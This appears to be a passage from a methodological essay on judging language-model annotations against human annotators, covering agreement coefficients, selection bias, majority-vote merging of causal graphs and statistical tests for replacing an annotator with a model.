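Gwet's coefficient (AC1), which Oren and colleagues used for the vignettes, is much steadier here and barely changes if the annotators jointly mark one more or one fewer report. Kappa treats every answer as a possible guess, made at the annotator's usual rates. Gwet assumed that annotators guess only on difficult items, and estimated the share of such items from how evenly the answers are split. When 94 percent of the answers are "absent", the estimated share is low. Chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.11, and the coefficient is 0.91.

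A stable coefficient can be the less useful one. The annotators marked siderosis in ten reports between them and agreed on only two of those. F1 for "present" is 0.33, close to kappa, and balanced accuracy is 0.65. A researcher looking for patients with siderosis should worry about these annotations, but wouldn't know that from Gwet's 0.91.

In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), measured agreement depends greatly on the choice of coefficient. The researchers had a language model, DeepSeek V3, split Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues and fill in a template for each. Two raters with doctorates in tax law scored the results from 1 to 5. On the form of the summaries (readability and legal language), they gave the same score for 22 of 28 issues (78.6 percent) and never differed by more than a point. Yet kappa was −0.11, and a weighted version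 of Gwet's coefficient (AC2) was 0.98.

The published averages are enough to reconstruct the ratings. Both annotators gave a 5 on 22 issues. On the other six, one gave a 5 and the other a 4, with the first annotator giving the 4 on four issues and the second on two. Chance agreement under kappa is therefore 0.806, slightly higher than the observed agreement of 0.786, which makes kappa negative.

Two changes produce the jump to 0.98. Using Gwet's estimate of chance agreement alone gives 0.74. The weights account for the rest of the increase because they give 15/16 of full credit to ratings one point apart on a five-point scale. With these weights, two people who chose between 4 and 5 by tossing coins would score about 0.94. Piccioli and colleagues found AC2 values of at least 0.93 for all nine qualities they rated, and describe agreement as uniformly high. These values show that both annotators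 rated the model's work highly, but not that they agreed on which summaries were better.

Kappa and AC2 even rank the qualities differently. The annotators gave the same rating only 64 percent of the time on whether an issue was stated at the right level of generality. Their ratings varied more on this quality, and AC2 was 0.93, the lowest of the nine qualities, while kappa with the same weights was 0.48. Publishing the table of counts with any coefficient avoids most of this confusion.

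Common answers can also inflate plain accuracy. The melanoma form has a field for the size of any cancer deposit in the sentinel node, which most reports don't need to include. The model scored 0.98 on this field and the annotators scored 0.97. If two blanks count as a match, as the published formula implies, a model that always left the field blank could also have scored high.

### Picking the best of 90

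For each dataset, the medical researchers ranked the 90 combinations of model and prompt and compared the best one with the annotators. They don't mention setting any reports aside, so they apparently used the same reports to choose the best combination and to score it. This favours the model, because the top score out of 90 is usually due partly to luck, and the annotators weren't chosen for their scores.

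The advantage from selecting the best combination depends on how uncertain the scores are. If 90 combinations were equally good and their chance errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 2.5 standard errors on average. Based on the published intervals, that is about 0.04 for the soft-tissue reports in either language, more than the model's leads of 0.03 and 0.02. For the melanoma reports it is about 0.01, well below the model's lead of 0.05. The actual advantage from selection was probably smaller, because all the combinations were tested on the same reports, many were clearly worse, and the researchers ranked them by their order on individual fields instead of their average score. Luck in selection could therefore explain the soft-tissue leads but not the melanoma lead.

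Intervals based on resampled reports also leave out variation between runs of the same model. Piccioli and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 twice on the same 50 judgments with identical settings. The two runs agreed on which legal sources mattered with an F1 of 0.73, about the same as the model's agreement with either annotator. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.97. Invented citations, which a later filter removes, caused some of the difference between runs. Even so, the combination that scores best in one run might not score best in another.

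An evaluator can remove the selection advantage by choosing the combination on half the reports and comparing it with people on the other half. The second half should contain the doubly annotated reports, which are the scarcest. The evaluator could also choose on six datasets and test on the seventh, which would also show whether a hospital can rely on a combination that did well elsewhere. Mistral Small ranked first overall but on only two of the seven datasets.

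Revising the reference during development can also bring it closer to the models' answers. For the liver tumours, the researchers wrote prompts from the first annotations, found gaps and ambiguities when they used the prompts, and then updated the annotations. This is a sensible way to build a clear form, but only one doctoral student made the reference. Without a second person's independent answers, we can't tell how much of the agreement behind the 0.95 score came from the revisions.

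## Eleven experts' causal graphs merged into one reference

A single doctoral student made the reference for the liver tumour reports, whereas *iTAG* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used eleven annotators. Each drew causal graphs for 1,500 texts, and a majority vote merged the eleven graphs for each text into one reference. The vote removes most individual slips, but it can also produce a graph that no annotator would accept, and the merged graph doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed.

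iTAG is a method for generating texts from causal graphs, so that researchers can test programs that extract causes without paying people to annotate. Wang and colleagues needed real texts with human annotations to check that programs do about as well on real texts as on generated ones.

### From eleven graphs to one

Wang and colleagues took 500 texts from each of three collections: hospital notes, financial documents and Supreme Court cases. They removed duplicates and very short documents. A language model then listed the most important concepts in each text, and they kept only texts with three to ten concepts. The annotators all worked from the same list, so they couldn't disagree about the nodes, and any important cause missing from the list was missing from all eleven graphs.

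Each annotator decided, for every ordered pair of concepts, whether the text supported the first as a direct cause of the second. A text with six concepts has 30 such pairs, and the whole collection has 61,488. Under the guidelines, annotators could link the start of a chain to its end only if the text also supported a direct link. The annotation software flagged cycles, and annotators had to remove them before submitting a graph.

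A link entered the reference if at least six of the eleven people had marked it. Wang and colleagues call the result an expert consensus, though they describe these people only as trained annotators. The training consisted of a written guide, practice rounds with feedback and a short qualifying test.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79, calculated with each pair of concepts as a separate yes-or-no item. Annotators agree on whole graphs less often than this suggests. If a fifth of all pairs are linked, an alpha of 0.79 means that two annotators differ on about 7 percent of pairs, or about two of the 30 pairs in a text with six concepts. If those differences fell at random, the two would draw identical graphs for only about one such text in eight.

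Wang and colleagues flagged links with five or six votes, where one changed vote would reverse the result. They also flagged texts with unusually many such links, and checked all these cases for ambiguous guidelines and misuse of the software. The majority vote normally stood, so this was more an audit than an adjudication.

Wang and colleagues then scored three extraction programs against the reference. One was a prompt for GPT-5 Pro, whose F1 fell from 0.82 on texts with three concepts to 0.47 on texts with ten. After they removed the effect of graph size, the programs' F1 scores on real and generated texts correlated at 0.93. With eleven graphs per text, an evaluator could also score each annotator against the majority of the other ten, with a rule for five-five ties. That would show how much people's F1 also falls on texts with more concepts.

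### What a majority vote cancels

If each annotator misjudged 5 percent of pairs at random, six or more of the eleven would make the same mistake on only about six pairs in a million. The generated texts can be used to check this, because the same eleven people annotated them and the intended graph is known. The majority graph matched the intended one closely, with an F1 of at least 0.95. But in texts with ten concepts, which have 90 pairs, it had on average 0.98 extra links and 0.71 missing links compared with the intended graph.

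Random slips can't explain mismatches at that rate, so most of the mismatches must come from readings that at least six people shared. Wang and colleagues found, for example, that some texts left out an intermediate step, which made an indirect cause look direct. The annotators may have read such a text correctly, as with the trauma vignettes that expressed links their writer hadn't intended, and voting provides no way to distinguish a shared mistake from a shared correct reading.

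A vote also turns divided opinion into a definite answer. Suppose 55 percent of competent readers would draw a certain link. A panel of eleven would include it 63 percent of the time, and two such panels would disagree about it almost half the time. When the link is included, it looks the same in the merged graph as one that all eleven people drew.

### A cycle that nobody drew

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, imagine an aid agency that asks three experts how crop yields (a), famine (b) and political conflict (c) affect each other:

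| | a→b | b→c | c→a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Expert 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Expert 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

None of the three experts' graphs contains a cycle, but the majority graph does, running from crop yields to famine to conflict and back to crop yields. Two experts drew each link, and each expert left out a different one. Such a cycle could exist, since a famine can start a conflict that ruins the next harvest, but no expert described it.

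The same thing can happen with eleven annotators. If four draw the first expert's graph, four the second's and three the third's, the links get seven, eight and seven votes. Wang and colleagues' audit flags only links with five or six votes, so it wouldn't flag any of these.

Wang and colleagues expected cycles in the majority graphs. They calculated two measures of structural difference, one of which works only on graphs without cycles. Before doing so, they repeatedly removed the link with the fewest votes from any remaining cycle, breaking ties by the order of the concepts. In the famine example all three links are tied, so the order of the concept list would determine which expert's graph becomes the reference.

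No cleverer way of counting votes avoids the problem altogether. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more concepts, no rule for merging graphs can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of graphs without cycles.
- It always returns a graph without cycles.
- It decides each link from the votes on that link alone, and treats "yes" and "no" alike.
- It doesn't simply copy the graph of one person chosen in advance.

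*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) proves a similar result for many other kinds of graphs. It also describes the best-known case, Condorcet's voting paradox of 1785, in which one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x.

A higher threshold does rule out cycles. With *n* annotators and *m* concepts, a threshold of *k* votes is safe if

*k* > *n*(*m* − 1)/*m*

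When *n* annotators each draw a graph of the same *m* concepts, the merged graph cannot contain a cycle if each of its links is missing from fewer than *n*/*m* of their graphs. A cycle would have at most *m* links, so fewer than *n* annotators could have left any of them out, and at least one would have drawn the whole cycle, which the software prevents. With eleven annotators, each link therefore needs at least eight votes if there are three concepts and ten votes if there are ten. With the three famine experts, each link would need all three votes, which leaves the merged graph empty.

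An easier way to prevent cycles is for annotators to agree on the order of events first, then draw links only from earlier events to later ones. The merged graph will then have no cycles, whatever threshold is used.

Voting on each link separately can also lose a causal claim that everyone agrees on. Suppose three annotators all think drought leads to famine, but one draws the path through crop failure, another through food prices and another through migration. No link gets more than one vote, so the majority graph is empty. Bradley and colleagues raise this kind of case but offer no solution.

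### Other ways to combine the graphs

An adjudicator can go back to the text, which voting doesn't allow, and might find in the famine example that the conflict began before the famine, which would rule out the link from famine to conflict. An adjudicator can also reject a link that most annotators drew by mistake. But the reference then depends on one person, who has seen the annotators' proposals and may be too ready to accept them, as the students who reviewed parsers' output were. If a group instead discusses the links one at a time and rejects any that would close a cycle, the result depends on the order. Starting with a→b and b→c gives the first expert's graph, while starting with b→c and c→a gives the second's.

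Another option is to use the annotator's graph with the smallest average distance to the others. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) presents this as a generalisation of majority voting that works for any output with a distance function. Because one person drew the whole graph, it has no cycles and its links fit together, but it also contains all of that person's mistakes. In the famine example all the experts' graphs tie, because any two of them have an F1 of 0.50.

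An evaluator could instead search all graphs without cycles for the one closest to the annotators' graphs, which would let individual annotators' mistakes cancel out. Endriss and Grandi warn that such searches are usually too slow to be practical. Ten concepts allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ such graphs. The search is easy for the famine experts' graphs, but it ends in the same three-way tie.

Weighting the links preserves the votes. Let *w*<sub>e</sub> be the share of annotators who drew link *e*, and let the model's graph have |M| links. A weighted version of F1 is

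score = 2 × (sum of *w*<sub>e</sub> over the model's links) / (|M| + sum of *w*<sub>e</sub> over all links)

A link that all eleven annotators drew counts fully, and a link with five votes counts 0.45. If every annotator drew the same number of links, the score equals the model's average F1 against the individual graphs. No output can reach 1 unless the annotators were unanimous. Weighting doesn't prevent cycles either. In the famine example, the cycle scores 0.80, higher than the 0.67 that each expert's own graph scores.

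An evaluator could also give the annotators unequal weights. *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines graphs that programs have estimated from numerical data, and gives more weight to graphs that better predict held-out data. A hospital note comes with no such data, so an evaluator would need some texts with known answers to justify trusting one annotator more than another.

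Finally, the evaluator can keep all the experts' graphs, run the model several times, and compare the two sets. The comparison should cover which links occur together as well as how often each link occurs. Suppose a model draws all three links of the famine cycle in two runs out of three and none in the other. Each link then occurs two-thirds of the time, exactly as it does among the experts, even though every expert drew two links and the model never did.

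### The same output under different references

Suppose six of eleven annotators read a text one way and draw links {1,2,3}, while the other five read it another way and draw {1,4}. One model draws {1,4} and another draws {2,3}:

| Reference | Score of {1,4} | Score of {2,3} |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, {1,2,3} | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Closest annotator's graph, also {1,2,3} | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Links weighted by votes | 0.64 | 0.48 |
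| Average F1 against all eleven graphs | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Five experts drew exactly {1,4}, so their graphs would score only 0.40 against the majority graph, as the output {1,4} does. The output {2,3} scores 0.80. When links are weighted by votes, {1,4} scores higher than {2,3} because it includes the only link that everyone drew. If an adjudicator chose the minority's graph as the reference, {1,4} would score 1.0 and {2,3} would score 0. The best-match scoring used for the student essays would also give {1,4} a score of 1.0, but it would give {2,3} 0.80.

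### Human uncertainty and a single label

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, studied how disagreement between people affects comparisons with a single label. One of their datasets was MNLI, in which five people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They divided the items by how many people had agreed, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha among the people and between the majority label and the most frequent answer of Claude 3 Sonnet:

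| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model and majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model contradicted about 11 percent of the unanimous answers, but this doesn't show in the overall figure, where the model appears to match people. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels create an illusion that models approximate the majority.

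Comparing the two alphas in each row is less informative than it looks, because alpha among people is 1.00 in the second row only because Elangovan and colleagues selected items on which people agreed. A sixth person would probably have contradicted some of the unanimous answers too. The 11 percent is still useful because a model is more likely to be wrong when it rejects an answer all five people gave than when it takes a side in a split vote.

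Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller that answers at random. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, a random answer always matches one of them, so on disputed questions the random labeller agrees with each person half the time. Over a whole dataset, though, it agrees with people more than they agree with each other only if they disagree on more than half the questions, which is more often than if they had both guessed.

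The choice of human label can also change which model looks best. In another dataset, people disagreed strongly about the relevance of 19 percent of the summaries. On these summaries, Mistral Large 2 correlated best with the median human rating (0.42, compared with 0.36 for Claude 3 Sonnet). When one annotator's ratings were used instead, Sonnet was ahead, 0.22 to 0.19. With only about 300 summaries, neither difference is reliable, so the evaluator shouldn't have named a winner in either case.

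These models are now old, and the newer ones that Nakamura and colleagues tested did match human agreement on yes-or-no labels. Overall results like this are still easier to interpret when the evaluator reports the unanimous items separately.

For ratings that depend on taste, Elangovan and colleagues propose comparing the distributions of human and model ratings. They group items by the median human rating, pool the human ratings and the model's ratings separately within each group, and measure the difference between the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical. When they plotted these distributions, they found that Mistral Large 2 hardly ever gave a summary the top mark for coherence, although the median human rating was the top mark for about a quarter of the summaries. Pooling can hide errors on individual items, because a model could swap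 its ratings of two items in the same group and get the same divergence. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting correlations too.

### Keeping the votes or choosing one answer

Elangovan and colleagues argue that a single label is enough only when there is little ambiguity, and that disagreement can be a valuable signal. For causal graphs, reporting a six-to-five vote lets users know that the text may support two readings. Cycles can also be informative. *Bootstrap aggregation and confidence measures to improve time series causal discovery* (2023) merges graphs estimated from resampled data by majority vote, and treats a cycle as a sign of great uncertainty in that part of the graph.

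However, many uses need a single answer. The aid agency has to decide whether to spend its money on food or mediation. It may also want to know how likely a famine is, and Bradley and colleagues calculate such probabilities only after merging the experts' graphs into one. Keeping every vote also preserves errors, since one dissenting vote in eleven is often just a mistake unless the same people dissent every time. Finding out whether they do requires tests that compare groups of annotators.

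An evaluator can meet both needs by publishing the merged graph with the votes for each link, including those left out of it. Users who need a single graph can use the merged one, and evaluators can check whether a model's errors are mostly on links with ten or eleven votes or on links with five or six. Errors on links with ten or eleven votes are much stronger evidence against the model.

### Agreement on copying a diagram

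Annotators can agree almost perfectly on a reference without having done the task that the model is tested on. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) built the ReCITE benchmark from 292 academic papers, each with one main causal diagram. Undergraduate economics students created the reference by copying the arrows of each diagram into a list. A second annotator also copied 37 of the diagrams, and the two versions differed on 27 of about 880 arrows, for an F1 of 0.984.

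This shows that the students copied the diagrams accurately. The models had a much harder task, because they had to work out the graph from the paper's text without seeing the diagram. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an F1 of 0.297 when only links in the diagram counted, and 0.535 when it also got credit for links that the text supports but the diagram lacks. The difference between either score and 0.984 doesn't measure how far models fall short of human readers, because the students didn't draw graphs from the text.

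The diagram is also only one of the graphs a careful reader could draw. Between 85 and 90 percent of the models' links had some support in the text, but only 17 to 33 percent matched the diagrams. About 12 percent of the diagrams' concepts don't appear in the text, even indirectly. Around 90 percent of the diagrams contain feedback loops, which iTAG's annotators weren't allowed to draw. The two projects would therefore have produced different references from the same paper.

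Saklad and colleagues attribute the low scores to fundamental limits in the models' causal reasoning, noting that giving the models all the concept names raised the best F1 only to 0.551. This shows that naming the concepts isn't the main difficulty, but the models still had to guess which of the many plausible links each paper's authors chose to draw. To find out how much of the shortfall comes from those choices, several people would have to draw graphs from the same texts, with the same list of concepts and without seeing the original diagrams.

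## Statistical tests for replacing an annotator with a model

When several people have annotated the same texts, an evaluator can test whether a model could replace one of them. An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to this because an evaluator with less data is more likely to report "no difference". With ten texts, almost any difference between the model and the people will fail to reach significance.

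In a non-inferiority test, the evaluator sets a margin in advance, equal to the largest acceptable shortfall of the model relative to human annotators. The test starts from the assumption that the model falls short by at least this margin, and the model passes only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test adds a limit in the other direction, so a model can also fail by scoring too far above the human annotators.

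### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a non-inferiority test that compares the model with each annotator in turn. They recommend at least three annotators. With two, the test only shows whether the model is closer to one person than the other person is, as in the therapy sessions. The test has six steps:

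1. **Leave one annotator out.** The others serve as the reference.
2. **Score that person and the model against the rest.** For labels, the score on an item is the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. For structured outputs, it is the average similarity to the remaining annotators' outputs. If *m* people annotated the item and *j* is the person left out, the model's score is

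   S(model) = [1 / (*m* − 1)] × Σ sim(model, *k*), summed over every annotator *k* except *j*

   and person *j*'s score follows the same formula.
3. **Count how often each does at least as well as the other.** Let ρ<sub>model</sub> be the share of items on which the model scores at least as high as the person, and ρ<sub>person</sub> the share on which the person scores at least as high as the model. A tie counts for both.
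4. **Test the difference against the margin.** The model beats the annotator if ρ<sub>model</sub> is significantly greater than ρ<sub>person</sub> − ε, where ε is the margin. The usual test is a one-sided paired t-test, which needs at least 30 items.
5. **Correct for multiple tests.** Every extra annotator is another chance of a lucky win, so the p-values have to meet stricter thresholds.
6. **Count the annotators beaten.** The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

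For a worked item, suppose a third annotator, C, joins A and B from the earlier example. A drew the causal links {1,2,3,4,5}, B drew {1,2,3,6,7,8}, C draws {1,2,4,6}, and a model draws {1,2,3,9}. With F1 as the similarity, the scores are:

| Left out | Person's average F1 with the other two | Model's average F1 with the same two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.55 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.61 | (0.60 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.55 | A is ahead |
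| B | (0.55 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.57 | (0.67 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.58 | Model is ahead |
| C | (0.67 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.63 | (0.67 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.63 | Tie |

The model leads B by only 0.01, but this counts as much as a lead of 0.50 would. The model also ties with C, even though the model drew link 9, which nobody else drew and which may be false.

Suppose the model scores higher than annotator A on 45 of 100 texts, lower on 40, and the same on 15. Then ρ<sub>model</sub> is 0.60 and ρ<sub>person</sub> is 0.55. The p-value is 0.054 with a margin of 0.1 and 0.004 with a margin of 0.2.

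For the correction, Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false to 5 percent. With three annotators, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them, in order, with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.015 and 0.20, the model beats two of the three annotators and passes.

### Choosing the margin

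Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They reason that replacing an expert saves more money and that expert annotations are more reliable. The results in the last example would therefore fail with the crowd-worker margin and pass with the expert margin.

That is an odd rule for a medical form, where a wrong tumour grade may matter far more than an expert's time. Calderon and colleagues accept any margin that researchers can justify, and they list the consequences of mistakes among the possible reasons. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with margins below 0.05, so readers learn little from a pass unless they also know the margin.

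The number of items needed also depends on the margin, and on how often the model and the person tie. Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items usually suffice, but nine of their ten datasets have labels or ratings, which often tie. F1 scores between graphs tie less often. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the annotator. A standard approximation gives the number of items at which it has an 80 percent chance of beating that person, before any correction for multiple tests:

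| Margin | Items needed if 70% are ties | Items needed if none are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 46 | 155 |
| 0.15 | 82 | 275 |
| 0.10 | 185 | 618 |

An evaluator of causal graphs should therefore plan for more than 100 texts, unless the model is clearly better than the people.

### The best possible model predicts the majority vote

Calderon and colleagues average ρ<sub>model</sub> over all annotators to compare models with each other. They prove that a model that always predicts the majority vote would get a perfect 1 on labels, as would a model that always predicts the average rating on numerical ratings scored by squared error.

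The proof for labels has two cases. If the person left out gave the majority label, the model gave the same label, so they tie. If the person gave another label, leaving them out removes one vote from that label and none from the majority label, so the model matches more of the remaining people. The theorem holds even if the majority is wrong.

The theorem doesn't cover the similarity version, and for graphs a majority vote on each link can do very badly. Suppose five annotators each draw four links, and every pair of annotators shares exactly one link that nobody else drew. No link has more than two votes, so the majority graph is empty. It scores 0 against every annotator, while the annotators score 0.25 against each other, so it loses to all five.

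### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Five datasets have labels, such as the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and four have ratings, such as the quality of summaries or the asymmetry of skin lesions. In the tenth, KiloGram, 50 crowd workers wrote short descriptions of what abstract tangram shapes look like.

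With a plain prompt, at least one model passed on eight of the ten datasets. On a ninth, SummEval's summary ratings, models passed only after the researchers added four examples to the prompt. These models are now old, so the pass rates are mainly of historical interest, but two results reveal weaknesses in the method.

In SummEval, Mistral 7B had the best average ρ<sub>model</sub> with the plain prompt, although its ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.12. For 89 percent of summaries, the majority of the experts gave the top mark for consistency, and Mistral was the only model that gave it about as often. A model that always gave the top mark would pass the test. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with a rare majority label. The same problem would arise if an evaluator split a causal graph into yes-or-no questions about each possible link, since most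 possible links are absent and a model that drew none would tie on most questions. Comparing whole graphs by F1 avoids this because F1 ignores links that are absent from both graphs.

They ran the similarity version only on KiloGram, and the result depended on which embedding model measured similarity. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat 66 percent of the annotators with one embedding model, and 62, 42 and 32 percent with three others, so the same descriptions passed the test with only two of the four. With the first embedding model, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o had nearly the same average similarity (0.79 and 0.78), yet GPT-4o beat only 20 percent of the annotators.

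### Replacing one annotation per item

The Alternative Annotator Test requires the evaluator to know who annotated what, and each person to have annotated enough items for a separate test. Many collections don't meet these conditions, because hundreds of workers each annotate a few items or because the published data omit their identities. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, proposed a non-inferiority test that needs only three or more human annotations per item, whoever made them. It works as follows:

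1. Draw items at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the dataset.
2. For each item drawn, pick three human annotations at random. Make a second panel in which the model's annotation replaces one of the three.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
4. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.
5. Repeat the whole procedure several hundred times. The model passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

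The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha) × 3/*k*

where *k* is the number of annotations in each panel. If human agreement is 0.40 and panels have three annotations, the margin is 0.1 × 0.60, or 0.06, so the mixed panels' alpha can fall to 0.34. If human agreement is 0.90, the margin is only 0.01. The factor 3/*k* reduces the margin for larger panels, where one replaced annotation has less effect.

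A loss of 0.06 in a mixed panel's alpha understates the gap between human–human and model–human agreement, because only two of the panel's three pairs include the model. If the model uses each label about as often as people do, alpha falls by two-thirds of that gap, so a loss of 0.06 corresponds to a gap of 0.09. With enough items, a model that agrees with people at 0.32 would therefore pass as a replacement for people who agree with each other at 0.40.

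Omar and colleagues chose the constant 0.1 by simulation. They generated items with known correct labels and gave the people and the model different error rates. With 200 items, the model passed 98 percent of the time when it was more accurate than the people, and less than 5 percent of the time when it was less accurate. With 100 items, the more accurate model passed 88 percent of the time. It passed 82 percent of the time with 200 items when questions had only two possible answers. This lower rate matters when an evaluator splits a graph into yes-or-no questions about links.

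### Eighteen models on twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using 300 items from each. Not every model accepts every kind of input, so they tested 201 pairs of model and dataset. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, the model passed in 71 pairs (35 percent). When they tried up to five prompting methods with each model and counted a pass with any of them, the number rose to 95 (47 percent).

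The second figure is somewhat generous because each attempt has its own chance of a false pass and, as in the medical study, the researchers chose the best prompt on the same items they used for the test.

Whether a model passed the test depended more on the task than on the model. Every model tested on text passed for star ratings of restaurant reviews. With the default prompt, none passed for the intensity of loneliness in a text, where human agreement was 0.90 and the best mixed panels reached only 0.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, the mixed panels agreed more than the human panels did.

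The test can be checked against known labels on one dataset, CIFAR-10H, in which people sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The average annotator was right 94 percent of the time. Of 45 combinations of model and prompt, nine were at least that accurate, and eight of those nine passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

This is good evidence that the test works when people nearly always agree on the right answer. It is weaker evidence for tasks with several defensible answers, where a similar check isn't possible.

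Different tests can also give different results on the same data. Omar and colleagues compared their newer test with the Alternative Annotator Test at a margin of 0.1, using the nine datasets where both can run. The two tests gave the same result for 68 of 94 model-dataset pairs. Their totals were almost equal, at 44 and 42 passes, but on a dataset about irony, nine models passed the newer test and none passed the older one. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed the newer test and nine passed the older one. Nobody knows which results are right, so an evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results.

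### Equivalence tests and models that raise agreement

He and colleagues instead ask whether a model can join a group of annotators unnoticed. They replace each annotator in turn with the model, recalculate alpha, and run an equivalence test on the average change. Their margin is a fraction of the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people who annotated the same items.

Using human variation to set the margin is sensible in principle, but the estimate is fragile. If two groups happen to have nearly the same alpha, the margin shrinks towards zero and no model can pass. He and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on two datasets:

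| Dataset | Margin | Alpha, people only | Alpha with the model | Alpha with random labels | p-value, model | p-value, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 0.025 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.164 | 0.004 | 0.505 |
| PolitiFact (truthfulness of statements) | 0.034 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.155 | 0.092 |

The model passed the test on MovieLens and failed it on PolitiFact, although it barely changed alpha on either dataset. On PolitiFact, random labels came closer to passing than the model did. Each PolitiFact group had 43 annotators, so replacing one of them has little effect on alpha, whatever the replacement answers.

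Another problem with the p-values is that the t-test uses the number of bootstrap resamples as its sample size, so adding resamples can make a result look more certain without any new data. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as the number of resamples rose. Omar and colleagues avoid this by basing the verdict directly on the percentiles of the resampled results.

An equivalence test also rejects a model that raises agreement. When Omar and colleagues added an upper limit to their test and kept the same margin, the pass rate for simulated models that were more accurate than people fell from 98 to 3 percent. Rejecting such models is wrong when an evaluator wants the most accurate labels, but it makes sense in a study of how people's opinions vary, since a model that always gives the most typical answer would hide the variation.

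For graphs, the choice between a non-inferiority test and an equivalence test matters for models whose graphs fall between those of the annotators. A model that draws the links A and B agree on, plus some of the disputed ones, tends to raise the panel's agreement, so it would pass a non-inferiority test but could fail an equivalence test.

Demonstrating equivalence also takes many items. With a slightly wider margin, a simulated model with the same error rate as the human annotators passed the two-sided version of the test only 36 percent of the time with 200 items and 52 percent with 300.

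### What the tests can miss

A model that answers at random can pass if people hardly agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random model never passed when human agreement was above 0.1. It passed 6 to 12 percent of the time when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62 to 92 percent of the time below 0.05.

This follows from the formula for the margin. Under the earlier assumption about label frequencies, the lowest acceptable model–human agreement is the human alpha minus 0.15 × (1 − human alpha). This reaches zero when the human alpha is 0.13, so with a very large number of items, a random model could pass at a human alpha of 0.12 as well.

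Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their datasets have agreement of 0.12 or below, and these account for 39 of the 201 pairs, so the overall pass rates include some results that mean little.

Neither test can reveal mistakes that the annotators share, because both use the annotators as the only standard. In simulations where people tended towards the same wrong answers and the model did not, more accurate models passed 91 percent of the time instead of 98 percent.

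**Smaller groups of annotators.** A model may pass by following the larger of two groups. Suppose that eight of eleven annotators always draw {1,2,3} and the other three always draw {1,4}, because they interpret the instructions differently. A model that always draws {1,4} matches the smaller group exactly. It ties with those three in the Alternative Annotator Test, which counts as beating them once the margin is added, but it fails the test because it loses to the other eight, with an average F1 of 0.58 against their 0.82. A model that always draws {1,2,3} beats all eleven.

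Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two groups of different sizes. A model that followed the larger group could pass even when it made somewhat more errors than the human annotators did, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed unless the groups were close in size.

They suggest running the test separately within each group. In DICES-350, 123 people judged every conversation, and the dataset includes their age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of the 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups, including that one.

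These failures were narrow, and a model that must pass 13 tests will sometimes fail one by chance. They are a reason to collect more data from the groups concerned, but they don't prove that the models misrepresent those groups. The method also requires at least three annotators from the group on every item, which few collections of structured outputs could provide.

### Applying the tests to structured outputs

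None of the datasets in these three studies contains graphs, filled-in forms or lists of edits. KiloGram comes closest, but its short descriptions have no parts to match. The tests could work on structured outputs with the same calculations, but the evidence so far about error rates and sample sizes doesn't cover such outputs.

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the fewest changes. An evaluator can use F1 as the similarity measure because the test compares outputs only for the same text. If the score depends on which output is the reference, as F0.5 does, the reference should always come from the remaining annotators.

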